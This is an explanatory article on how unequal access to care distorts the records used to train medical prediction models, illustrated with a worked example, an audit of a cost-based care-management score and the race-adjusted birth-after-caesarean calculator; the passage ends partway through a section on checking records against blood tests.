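# How unequal access to healthcare distorts the data used to train medical prediction models

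## How unequal care enters medical records

A medical prediction model is a computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease, or to suffer a later event such as a hospital admission or death. Clinicians, hospitals and insurers use the estimates to decide whom to test, treat first or offer extra help. In many of these models, an algorithm rather than a person produced the rule that turns a patient's details into a risk. Developers gave the algorithm training data, which are the records of past patients whose outcomes were known. During training, the algorithm searched for the rule that best fitted those records.

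Each record supplies inputs and a label. The inputs are the information the model uses to make its prediction, such as age, blood pressure or family history. The label is the outcome it has to predict, such as a diagnosis of diabetes within two years. Often the records don't contain the outcome developers care about, so they use a recorded proxy instead. For example, one score for choosing patients for extra care used medical costs as a proxy for illness.

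Nearly all of this information is a by-product of care. An electronic health record, the digital history a clinic or hospital keeps on each patient, contains what the staff saw, measured, decided and typed in. Two equally ill people who get different care therefore end up with different records, and the difference carries over into any model trained on those records.

### From symptom to training data

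A warehouse worker in her fifties might feel thirsty and tired for months because she has undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, in which blood sugar stays too high and slowly damages the heart, kidneys, eyes and nerves. Before her illness can become a usable record in a training set, several things have to happen in order, and each can go wrong for reasons unrelated to how ill she is. Most of the evidence in this section comes from the United States.

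The warehouse worker first has to seek care. *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024), by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, links missing or inadequate insurance to delayed and forgone care. It also lists caring duties, transport, difficulty taking time off work, distrust and fear of discrimination as barriers. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024), patients gave similar reasons for delaying care, including out-of-pocket costs, nervousness and time off work. The National Academies' earlier report, *Unequal Treatment* (2003), cites a survey in which as many as one in five Spanish-speaking Latinos said language barriers had kept them from seeking care. If the warehouse worker doesn't seek care, her record contains nothing about diabetes, or she has no record at all.

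A clinician has to see a patient before recording her condition. Fewer practices accept patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and these patients may wait longer for an appointment. About 47% of Americans live in areas that the government classes as short of primary care staff, according to the National Academies, and roughly two thirds of those areas are rural. Some patients may go to an emergency department instead, where Black patients often wait longer and receive less urgent triage scores, which staff use to decide who is seen first. A visit may also produce little usable data. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which uninsured Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary care provider with an electronic record system.

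The clinician who sees her then has to think of diabetes and order a blood test. Even when cost and distance play no part in this step, the outcome can be unequal. The 2003 National Academies committee described one way this could happen. A doctor starts with an expectation about what a patient of a given age, sex, class or race is likely to have, and combines it with what the patient reports and what the examination shows. When the doctor finds the patient hard to understand, the doctor relies more on that expectation, and the decision fits the individual less well. This can happen without hostility, although the committee thought that prejudice and stereotyping could also contribute. It acknowledged that there was little direct research on doctors' decisions and that it had relied partly on theory.

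*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) later measured the testing step more directly. It found that Florida hospitals were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in a non-Black one, and that most of the gap arose because physicians tested Black patients less often. Stroke suits this kind of study better than most diseases do because researchers can often infer afterwards that a patient had one, even when the first physician missed it.

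*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) found that physicians tested too few high-risk patients for heart attack and too many low-risk ones. It attributed both errors to physicians relying on too simple a picture of risk and giving too much weight to striking signs such as chest pain. The finding concerns physicians' errors in general and does not by itself show a gap between social groups, but it is evidence against assuming that untested patients were low-risk.

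If the blood test comes back high, a clinician still has to make the diagnosis and enter it, usually as a code from the International Classification of Diseases, a standard list. Gianfrancesco, Tamang and colleagues (2018), in *Potential Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms Using Electronic Health Record Data*, suggest that poorer patients may more often attend teaching clinics, where documentation may be less accurate or simply different. They also point out that software commonly identifies patients with a disease by looking for a certain number of visits with a given code. Poorer patients, immigrants and people with psychosocial problems more often spread their care over several institutions, so they can fall short of that number at each one. If the warehouse worker has one diabetes visit at each of three unconnected clinics, a rule that requires two coded visits will miss her at all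 three.

Patients also receive unequal treatment. The 2003 National Academies committee reviewed studies in which Black patients, and in some cases Hispanic patients, were less likely than white patients to get appropriate heart medication or bypass surgery. Even patients with a prescription may struggle to fill it. In one study the committee cites, only one in four pharmacies in mainly non-white neighbourhoods stocked adequate opioid painkillers, compared with 72% in mainly white ones. The 2024 National Academies report describes similar gaps in stroke care, where minority patients and women less often receive clot-dissolving drugs. The drug or operation appears in the data as an input, and its effect on the patient shows up later in labels such as readmission or death.

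Finally, someone has to follow up with the patient. If she changes clinics, her record at the old one stops, and it doesn't show whether she recovered or left. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* (2023) notes more generally that a missing diagnosis may mean that the patient had no disorder or that she received care elsewhere. For some patients, the first clear record of a disease is of a complication it caused. In a national study of hospital discharges that the National Academies cite, Black adults were on average 12 years younger than white adults at their first preventable hospital stay for uncontrolled diabetes.

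When developers assemble training data, they usually label a record without a diabetes code "no diabetes". The warehouse worker's age, weight and blood pressure then count as evidence that people like her do not get the disease. Gianfrancesco and colleagues describe a possible example of mistaking missing diagnoses for good health. Researchers who mapped which diseases occur together in health records found fewer such links among Hispanic and Latino patients. That could mean these patients were healthier, but poor access to care or language barriers could produce the same pattern.

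Unequal care distorts a model's inputs in a similar way. Chen and colleagues describe a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. Even without the result, a test order can be informative because it reflects the doctor's worry. But if doctors order tests more readily for some groups than for others, the same entry means different things for patients in different groups.

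### Which differences are unjust

Some differences in health are not unjust. Older people are sicker than younger ones, and catching an infection is often a matter of luck. In 1990 Margaret Whitehead, a British public health researcher, proposed the most widely cited test, defining health inequities as differences that are avoidable, unnecessary and unfair. Whitehead and Dahlgren restated the test for the World Health Organization in *Concepts and principles for tackling social inequities in health* (2006), requiring that a difference be systematic, produced by social processes, and unfair. Differences produced by social processes are avoidable because, they write, no law of nature requires poor children to die at twice the rate of rich ones.

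Fairness is the hard part of the definition, and Whitehead and Dahlgren concede that people's ideas of it vary. They still regard essentially all systematic health differences between socioeconomic groups within a European country as unfair, though readers with another theory of justice might want more argument for that. It is easier to accept their practical proposal to treat the health of better-off groups as a sign of what a society can already achieve, and so as the standard for everyone else. Comparisons with a "well-served group" in medical data rest on the same idea.

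The two US reports make a judgement of this kind about care. Congress requested the 2003 report, for which a National Academies committee examined only the racial and ethnic differences in quality of care that remain after accounting for access, clinical need and patients' informed preferences. Adjusting for socioeconomic factors shrank the gaps considerably and removed them in a few cases, but a gap remained in most studies. Patients' refusals of treatment explained little of it. The committee concluded that the disparities were real and, because they were associated with worse outcomes in many cases, unacceptable.

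Two decades later, its successor, a 2024 report by a National Academies committee, found "little progress" and called racial and ethnic inequity "a fundamental flaw of the U.S. health care system". Some gaps had narrowed for some groups at times, but there was no sustained trend. The committee preferred the word "inequities" to "disparities" to stress that the differences are avoidable and unjust.

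The 2003 definition is too narrow for work with medical data. It excludes patients who didn't seek care because they couldn't afford it, even though their records lack test results just as the records of patients whose doctors failed to order the tests do.

### Statistical and societal bias

People often call medical data "biased" without saying what kind of bias they mean. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it is. Societal bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should be. It can be present even when the data are representative and accurate, because the world they describe contains objectionable social structures.

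Statisticians use the term selective labels for data in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone sees. A model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again before trial can learn only from defendants whom a judge released, and a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan. In medicine, the decision to order a test plays the same role, but the missing outcomes are harder to spot. A detained defendant clearly has no outcome, while an untested patient's record lacks a diagnosis and so looks exactly like a healthy person's.

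Statistical bias also arises when measurement errors are larger for some groups than for others. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, arrest data will make that group look more criminal than it is. Undertesting has the opposite effect, making a group that doctors test less readily look healthier than it is.

Mitchell and colleagues then consider a case in which crime is measured perfectly, which would remove the statistical bias but not the societal bias. Amputation is a medical parallel. Among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, Black patients underwent amputations at 3.6 times the rate of white patients, according to the 2003 National Academies report. Those records may all be correct, in which case better record-keeping would not change the figure. Better care earlier on might have lowered it, though the amount can't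 be determined from the figure alone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that societal bias may have no technical solution.

Both can occur in the same patient. If the warehouse worker's diabetes goes undiagnosed for ten years and she then loses a foot, her record will be missing ten years of diabetes but will accurately show the loss of her foot.

### Three questions about a fairer record

"What would the data look like without the inequality?" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

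- **What would equal testing have revealed?** The equal-testing outcome is what the record would show if clinicians tested everyone as they test a well-served group. The warehouse worker's body is the same in this scenario. Only the record changes. Researchers can sometimes check the answer by testing people whom the health system missed.
- **What would equal treatment have changed?** The equal-treatment outcome is what a person's health would have been with the treatment that a well-served group receives. This is a counterfactual outcome, one that belongs to conditions that did not occur. If she went untreated for ten years, nobody can go back and observe her with treatment.
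- **What would a life without the injustice have produced?** This question reaches back to before she fell ill, to her income, housing, work and food. She might never have developed diabetes. No test or treatment given today can supply the answer.

People disagree on ethical grounds about which of these outcomes a model should predict. The arithmetic in a hypothetical example shows how much the outcomes can differ.

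### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 people (20%) with the same disease. Testing reaches 80% of the sick people in the better-served group and 50% in the worse-served group. If the test never errs, the records contain 160 cases from the better-served group and 100 from the worse-served group.

A model trained to predict recorded diagnoses will put the average risk at 16% for the better-served group and 10% for the worse-served one, if it can tell them apart through inputs such as postcode or type of insurance. If its developers check it against the same records, its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs, will look perfect. But its predictions are below the actual rate of disease by four percentage points for the better-served group and ten for the worse-served one. Testing both groups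 equally would raise the worse-served group's count of diagnoses from 100 to 160, but not to 200, because even the better-served group has 40 sick people who are undiagnosed.

Now take a different disease, which clinicians detect in everyone who has it. Again 200 people in each group are sick. Of those who get treatment 10% die, and of those who do not 30% die, and assume that the treatment itself accounts for the whole difference. Clinicians treat 90% of the sick in the better-served group and 60% in the worse-served group. The death rates among the sick are then:

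- better-served group: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%, or 24 deaths
- worse-served group: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%, or 36 deaths

These records contain no errors, and more testing would find no new cases because every case is already known. With equal treatment, the worse-served group would have 24 deaths instead of 36, so undertreatment causes 12 of its deaths.

The third question requires another assumption, that bad housing and dangerous work caused 50 of the 200 illnesses in the worse-served group. Without them, 150 people would have fallen ill, and 18 would have died at the 12% death rate under equal treatment. The register records the group's 36 actual deaths, but not the 24 that would have occurred under equal treatment or the 18 that would have occurred if the injustice in housing and work had also been absent.

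The direction of the distortion depends on the label. Missed diagnosis makes the worse-served group look healthier than it is, so a program that allocates help by predicted diagnoses will give it too little. Undertreatment makes the group sicker, and the records reflect this. A model trained on deaths may well direct more help to the group, but anyone who takes the 18% as the natural course of the disease will wrongly attribute the effects of poor care to the patients themselves.

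Some labels mix the two effects. Gianfrancesco and colleagues point out that records may hold only the more severe cases for certain groups. If the 100 recorded cases in the first part of the example were the worst of the 200, the worse-served group would have fewer recorded cases and a higher death rate per recorded case. A model that predicts who gets the disease would then underestimate that group's risk, while a model that predicts who dies after diagnosis would overestimate the risk of death for any milder case that a doctor diagnosed.

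## Two prediction tools used on patients

US health systems have used prediction tools trained on each kind of distorted label. One was a commercial score for choosing patients for extra care, which used medical costs as a proxy for illness. The other was a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after an earlier caesarean. The calculator's label was accurate because staff know whether a birth was vaginal or surgical, but a woman's care during labour can affect which happens.

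### A score trained on medical costs

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to help decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, they applied such scores to about 200 million people a year in the late 2010s. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used of these scores.

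The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. All were insured, most commercially and the rest through Medicare, so a lack of insurance can't explain the results. The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The health system automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

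The audit tested calibration. If the score works equally well for both groups, Black and white patients with the same score should turn out equally ill on average in the following year. In symbols, where *R* is the score, *Y* is the later outcome and E means the average:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

The researchers ran this test with health as the outcome and again with cost.

The score failed as a measure of health, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate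 that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. Black patients also had worse kidney function and more severe anaemia.

To estimate how the gap affected who got help, the researchers simulated a score without it. They compared white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, swapped them when the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on conditions that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. The 46.5% is therefore better read as a measure of how unequal the selection was than as a forecast of what a better score would achieve.

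### Why the score predicted cost well and need badly

The same score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the score only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong.

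This happened because equally ill patients did not cost the same. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific conditions constant. This gap does not appear in the overall averages because Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and so cost more overall, at $8,442 against $7,540.

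Suppose care costs $10,000 per condition for white patients and $8,000 for Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $40,000, so a score that predicts cost perfectly will rank them as equals. Improving the cost predictions would not help, because the difference in spending is real. Leaving out race would not help either, because past claims already reflect how much care each patient received.

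The audit did not measure what caused the spending gap, but Obermeyer and colleagues drew two explanations from earlier research. The first is poverty, which creates practical barriers to care even for insured patients. The second is that race affects care directly, through discrimination or the relationship between doctor and patient. They considered perhaps the strongest evidence for this to be a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Other studies have found that Black patients trust the health system less, and that doctors perceive Black patients' intelligence and pain tolerance differently.

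Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis for kidney failure. Some of those higher costs may come from illness that earlier care would have prevented. Poor access can therefore raise spending as well as lower it, although at this hospital it lowered spending overall.

Diagnosis counts are an imperfect check on the score, because they include only conditions that a clinician diagnosed and coded. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients did, 4.3 a year against 4.9, so their doctors may have had fewer chances to find chronic disease. If clinicians had recorded 90% of white patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients' conditions, the recorded averages of 3.8 and 4.8 would mean about 4.2 and 6.0 actual conditions, a gap of 42% instead of 26%. The recorded gap could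 also be too large, since Black patients had more emergency visits and hospital stays, where staff also record diagnoses. The blood tests make it unlikely that coding alone explains the gap, but those data are also incomplete, because a clinician has to order each test.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, again excluding race and changing only the label. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

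| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the other two. The Black share of the selected group nearly doubled between the first model and the third, though a developer comparing the models on accuracy might have thought the choice between them fairly unimportant. The share for the avoidable-cost model was in between, perhaps because poor access raises emergency spending while reducing other kinds.

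Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the health system had filled the same places at random from patients with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

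After the audit, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

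Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases are fixable. This one was fixable because the records already contained a better measure of illness than cost. If a disease is missing from the records, developers have no better measure to use instead.

### A calculator for births after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can often choose between scheduling another one and attempting labour. An attempt may end in a vaginal birth or an unplanned caesarean. Both choices can be safe and reasonable, so her preference matters a great deal. Doctors traditionally told patients that between 60% and 90% of attempts succeed.

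In 2007 the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a research group funded by the US National Institutes of Health, released a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a vaginal birth if she attempted labour after an earlier caesarean. Its inputs included her age, body mass index, reason for the earlier caesarean, and race and ethnicity. The main US professional body for obstetricians endorsed it, according to *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms*.

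The developers fitted the calculator to records of women who had attempted labour. In those records, Black and Hispanic women had succeeded less often than white women who were similar on the other inputs, so the calculator subtracted points from their scores. *Automating Racism* (Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Black and Hispanic women scored 5 to 15 percentage points lower on average than white women with identical clinical details.

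The records were probably right about how each birth ended, but a caesarean during labour depends on staff, who monitor the baby's heart rate, judge whether labour is progressing, and decide how long to wait before operating. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Cesarean Birth Trends in the United States* attributes racial gaps in caesarean rates to structural racism and implicit bias, and lists differences in how clinicians interpret heart rate tracings as one way bias could operate. If staff operate sooner on Black women, the lower success rate partly reflects those decisions, but the calculator presented it as a fact about the patient.

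No one can work out how large that part is from the success rates alone. Differences in health before labour could also contribute, and some of those may result from worse care or living conditions earlier in life. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* notes that researchers who adapted the calculator for use outside the United States left out race and ethnicity and found them unimportant. This suggests that the American difference is not a fixed biological one, though other countries also have different patient populations.

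The label is also selective, because success can be observed only in women who attempt labour. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Brittany Ranchoff, PhD, MPH, highlights limited labor after cesarean access* describes a study in which only 15.9% of US counties had a hospital offering vaginal birth after caesarean between 2016 and 2021. A woman living elsewhere might have had to travel to another county to attempt labour and have her outcome recorded.

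### How a low score could discourage an attempt

Some clinicians set a minimum score for attempting labour. They had a medical reason, since research by the MFMU Network had found that among women scoring below 60%, those who attempted labour had twice the rate of complications of those who scheduled a caesarean. But with a cut-off of 60%, a ten-point deduction that lowers a woman's score from 65% to 55% means she may no longer attempt labour.

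Rubashkin and colleagues studied how this worked at four US sites in 2019 and 2020, interviewing 17 clinicians and 31 patients and recording 14 prenatal visits. At one site, a doctor described a policy of performing a caesarean on anyone who scored below 63%. A Black patient with a score of 25% recalled that her doctor told her they would schedule surgery, and listed her weight, age and race as the reasons only after she pressed. Another patient, who had a Hispanic mother and a white father, could score 40% or 56% depending on whether her doctor recorded her as Hispanic or white. The doctor encouraged her to identify as white.

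Some other clinicians entered every patient as white, or stopped using the calculator, before its makers changed it. One Black patient who scored 12% attempted labour with her doctor's support and gave birth vaginally. Her success is consistent with the estimate, since about one in eight women with an accurate score of 12% should succeed. But a strict cut-off would have prevented the attempt, and her record would have shown only another caesarean.

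The study is good evidence of how a score could change a decision, but weaker evidence of how often this happened, because the researchers picked patients to cover a range of scores and 28 of the 31 lived in Northern California. Their conclusion that the calculator led to fewer attempts among Black and Hispanic women needs support from a larger sample.

Discouraging a woman from attempting labour may also harm her health. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that Black and Latinx patients had severe complications more often after planned repeat caesareans than after vaginal births, while white patients had similar rates after both. This comparison makes attempting labour look safer than it is, because it counts only the attempts that succeeded. Black patients whose attempts ended in an unplanned caesarean had the highest estimated risk of any racial group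 in the study. The risk of attempting labour depends on the risks of both vaginal birth and unplanned caesarean.

### What happened after the 2021 revision

In *Prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery in term gestations* (2021), Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues presented a replacement calculator that doesn't use race and ethnicity. The current website, the MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, still bases its estimates on births at the network's hospitals between 1999 and 2002. It carries a warning not to base a decision on the estimate alone.

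Removing race does not seem to have made the calculator less accurate. *Validation of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth after Cesarean* (Syed, McFadden and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 457 patients at an academic community hospital. It measured how often each version gave a higher predicted chance of success to a woman who delivered vaginally than to one who didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The old version scored 0.74 and the new one 0.75. The new version's predictions also agreed better with the observed success rates. However, only about 37 of the patients were Black, too few to show whether its predictions match the success rate among Black women.

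Nationally, the revision seems to have had little effect on births. *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) found that rates of attempted labour and of vaginal birth stayed the same, overall and in each of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. Success rates remained unequal, at 77.2% for white women, 75.0% for Hispanic women, 71.0% for Asian women and 67.0% for Black women.

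*Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts* (Foley, Blee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a single health system, the share of Black women who attempted labour after a caesarean rose from 47% before the pandemic to 59% after the revision. But the share of white women rose just as much, from 28% to 40%, and the revision had not removed any deduction from their scores, so something other than the revision probably explains much of the increase. Hispanic women who attempted labour after the revision succeeded more often than non-Hispanic women, 80% against 69%, although the old calculator would have lowered their scores for being Hispanic.

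The flat national trend has several possible explanations. Some clinicians had already stopped entering race, others may not have known about the new version, and many women had no nearby hospital that allowed an attempt. The old calculator may also have prevented fewer attempts than its critics feared. The national figures can't show which of these explanations are correct.

They do raise an awkward question about what the calculator should predict. If 67% of Black women's attempts succeed, a calculator without race may give some Black women an estimate that is too high for the care they will get. A woman choosing between labour and surgery has reason to want a realistic estimate. But if unequal care causes the gap, the remedy is better care during labour, whereas a lower score makes it harder for her to attempt labour at all. Estimating her chance under equal treatment requires further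 assumptions about what causes the gap.

### Race in other medical tools

The birth calculator was one of many tools that adjusted for race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) reviews several and finds that the effects of removing race vary. A common kidney equation raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle. This made their kidneys look healthier, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. Removing the adjustment gave them earlier access to care.

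Removing race from lung function equations has more mixed consequences. Older equations predicted lower lung capacity for Black patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker before a result looked abnormal. European and American respiratory societies endorsed equations without race in 2023. Researchers estimate that the change would double the number of Black adults eligible for compensation for lung impairment, but disqualify more Black adults from jobs such as firefighting. In another study, where surgeons reviewed hypothetical cases, the new equations reduced referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%, because surgeons are reluctant to operate on people with weak lungs.

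A 2024 review by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race from a tool depend on the clinical context. Removing race also doesn't change the label the tool is trained to predict. The cost-based score never used race, and it still selected too few Black patients.

### Use and oversight in late 2026

Clinical tools that don't use race are spreading, though slowly. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a November brief from the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the new kidney equation, published in 2021, unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations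 were still urging a nationwide switch to it for decisions about medication.

It is harder to find out how many health systems still use scores trained on cost. In 2019 cost was the industry's standard label, and the manufacturer in the audit planned to change its score in a later version. There is no public count of how many vendors made a similar change. Horsfall and colleagues point out that commercial developers often don't disclose their data or methods, so outsiders usually can't tell which label a score uses.

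Obermeyer returned to the subject in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), which discussed how far the industry had come since the audit. The episode emphasised that AI can analyse data very precisely, but that the context around the data determines whether the result is useful and fair. In the case the audit examined, a precise prediction of cost was unfair only because of how the health system used it.

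Runquist (2026) says in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that US federal requirements to check such tools are narrowing, while health systems are adopting AI faster than they build the means to detect unequal effects. Runquist wants the executives who buy the tools to audit them for equity before purchase, write transparency into the contract and monitor results by group afterwards. As federal requirements shrink, more depends on whether executives choose to do this. CHCF, a California health foundation, adds that clinicians, vendors, specialty societies and insurers share responsibility for clinical algorithms, which makes it hard to coordinate and lets harmful tools persist.

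### The limits of an audit

An audit compares a tool's output with some other measure, so its result depends largely on the measure chosen. The cost-based score passed an audit against spending but failed one against illness. Comparing the birth calculator's estimates with actual births would show whether they were accurate, but not whether staff had given every woman the same chance to continue labour.

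Auditors also need data that few outsiders can get. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the label and a separate set of health records for the same patients. With only the scores, they could have shown that the programme's patients were mostly white, but not that the Black patients it passed over were sicker than white patients it selected, or that the problem came from the label.

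The audit did not establish how much patients would gain from a place in the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, and the audit evaluated the score using that assumption without testing it. Some very ill patients may be too sick for a nurse's phone calls to help, while the calls might keep someone with fewer conditions out of hospital. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme.

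An audit based on medical records also cannot count illness that no clinician found. In the 2019 audit, if a patient with undiagnosed diabetes spent little on care, her low score would have looked correct when compared with either her costs or her recorded health. To find such patients, researchers would have to test people even when no doctor had thought it necessary.

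## Records checked against surveys, blood tests and testing rates

Some research projects test people whether or not a doctor would have ordered the test. A study may take blood from every volunteer on the day they join, and a national survey may send nurses to randomly chosen homes. Researchers can then check whether each person's medical record contains the conditions the tests found. Money, distance and doctors' suspicions affect the record but not the test, so comparing the two can show whose conditions are missing from the records.

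The usual measure is the missing share:

missing share = people with the condition but no record of it ÷ all people with the condition

In the earlier example with 200 sick people in each group, diagnoses were missing from the records for 20% of the better-served group and 50% of the worse-served one. Real studies have to estimate how many people have the condition from imperfect measures, such as patients' own answers or a single blood test, whose errors may also differ between groups. Comparing the missing shares helps assess whether the groups are tested equally, not whether they are treated equally.

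### Patients' answers compared with their records

All of Us is a US government research programme that collects survey answers and health records from volunteers. Zink and colleagues studied 134,513 participants who had linked records and had answered questions about getting care. Earlier studies mostly inferred access from race or insurance, but these participants reported it directly. In the previous year, 42.9% had trouble affording care ("cost-constrained care"), 34.6% had delayed it ("delayed care"), and many reported both. The remaining 46.4% reported neither ("standard care"). The share with standard care was 49.8% among white participants, 39.4% among Black participants and 32.5% among Hispanic participants.

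Participants also reported which of 37 conditions they had. For 29 of these (78%), the share of reported cases missing from the records was significantly higher among people with cost-constrained or delayed care than among those with standard care. The shares were 47% and 41% for hypertension, and 64% and 60% for depression.

These gaps are small compared with the amount missing from everyone's records. Part of the reason so much is missing is that All of Us has taken its records directly from participating health organisations, as *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data* explains, so diagnoses made elsewhere can be missing.

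Age may also explain some of the gap. Participants with standard care were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for those with cost-constrained care and 47 for those with delayed care. The comparison of the shares of conditions missing from records did not adjust for age. Younger people may have had a condition for less time, and so had fewer visits at which a doctor could record it.

Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict which of 52,046 participants without recorded type 2 diabetes would be diagnosed within two years, using only inputs from their records. The model's sensitivity, the share of people later diagnosed whom it had flagged as high-risk, was 66.4% in the standard-care group, 58.2% in the cost-constrained group and 57.0% in the delayed-care group. Adding participants' self-reported conditions as inputs raised sensitivity in the cost-constrained group to 69.4%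 and largely closed the gap. Adding only an indicator of standard care helped much less.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Only about 0.7% of the delayed-care group, some 130 people, got a diagnosis, so chance alone could shift the sensitivity by around eight points in either direction, far more than the published margin of less than one point. The groups also did not differ significantly in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients without using a cut-off. If the model gave younger people lower scores, a single cut-off would miss more of their cases even if the model ranked them well.

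Some of the improvement from asking patients may also have come from participants who already knew they had diabetes but whose diagnosis was recorded only later. The sample excluded people with a recorded diabetes diagnosis, but not people who said they had diabetes, and type 2 diabetes was one of the conditions in the survey. Identifying these people would still be useful to a clinic, but it is not the same as predicting new disease. All these figures come from the December 2024 preprint. The journal version is *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2026).

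### What patients can and cannot report

A survey can reveal diagnoses missing from one set of records, but only if patients know about them. If the warehouse worker has never had a blood test, she will say she does not have diabetes, and her answer will match her record. If undiagnosed disease is more common among people who put off care, the measured gap is too small.

Other errors could make it too large. Zink and colleagues treated every reported condition as real, so a participant who ticked a box by mistake counted as having a missing diagnosis. The survey's wording may have caused some of these mistakes, since it asked "Including yourself, who in your family has had" each condition. *Comparison of health measures between survey self-reports and electronic health records* lists imperfect recall and limited health literacy among the weaknesses of self-reports. In *Concordance Between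 Survey and Electronic Health Record Data*, patients' answers matched their records more often for conditions they did not have than for conditions they had.

These errors matter most if they are more common in one group. *Validation of Self-reported Medical Condition in the Taiwan Biobank* found that, for some disorders, self-reports agreed better with insurance claims among people with at least 12 years of education. If people with less education also have more trouble getting care, some of the apparent gap in records could come from differences in reporting. Mojtahedi, Bolourian and colleagues (2026) also used All of Us in *Discordance Between Electronic Health Records and Self-Reported Data*, and noted that mismatches could come from either poor documentation or differences among the people surveyed.

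### Blood tests regardless of need

Blood test results don't depend on what patients know about their health. UK Biobank, a British research project, took blood from volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010, without a clinician deciding who needed testing. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied 186,449 of these volunteers who had been with a general practice for at least a year. They looked for people whose results fell in the range for one of three diseases but who had no earlier diagnosis or self-report of that disease and no relevant medication.

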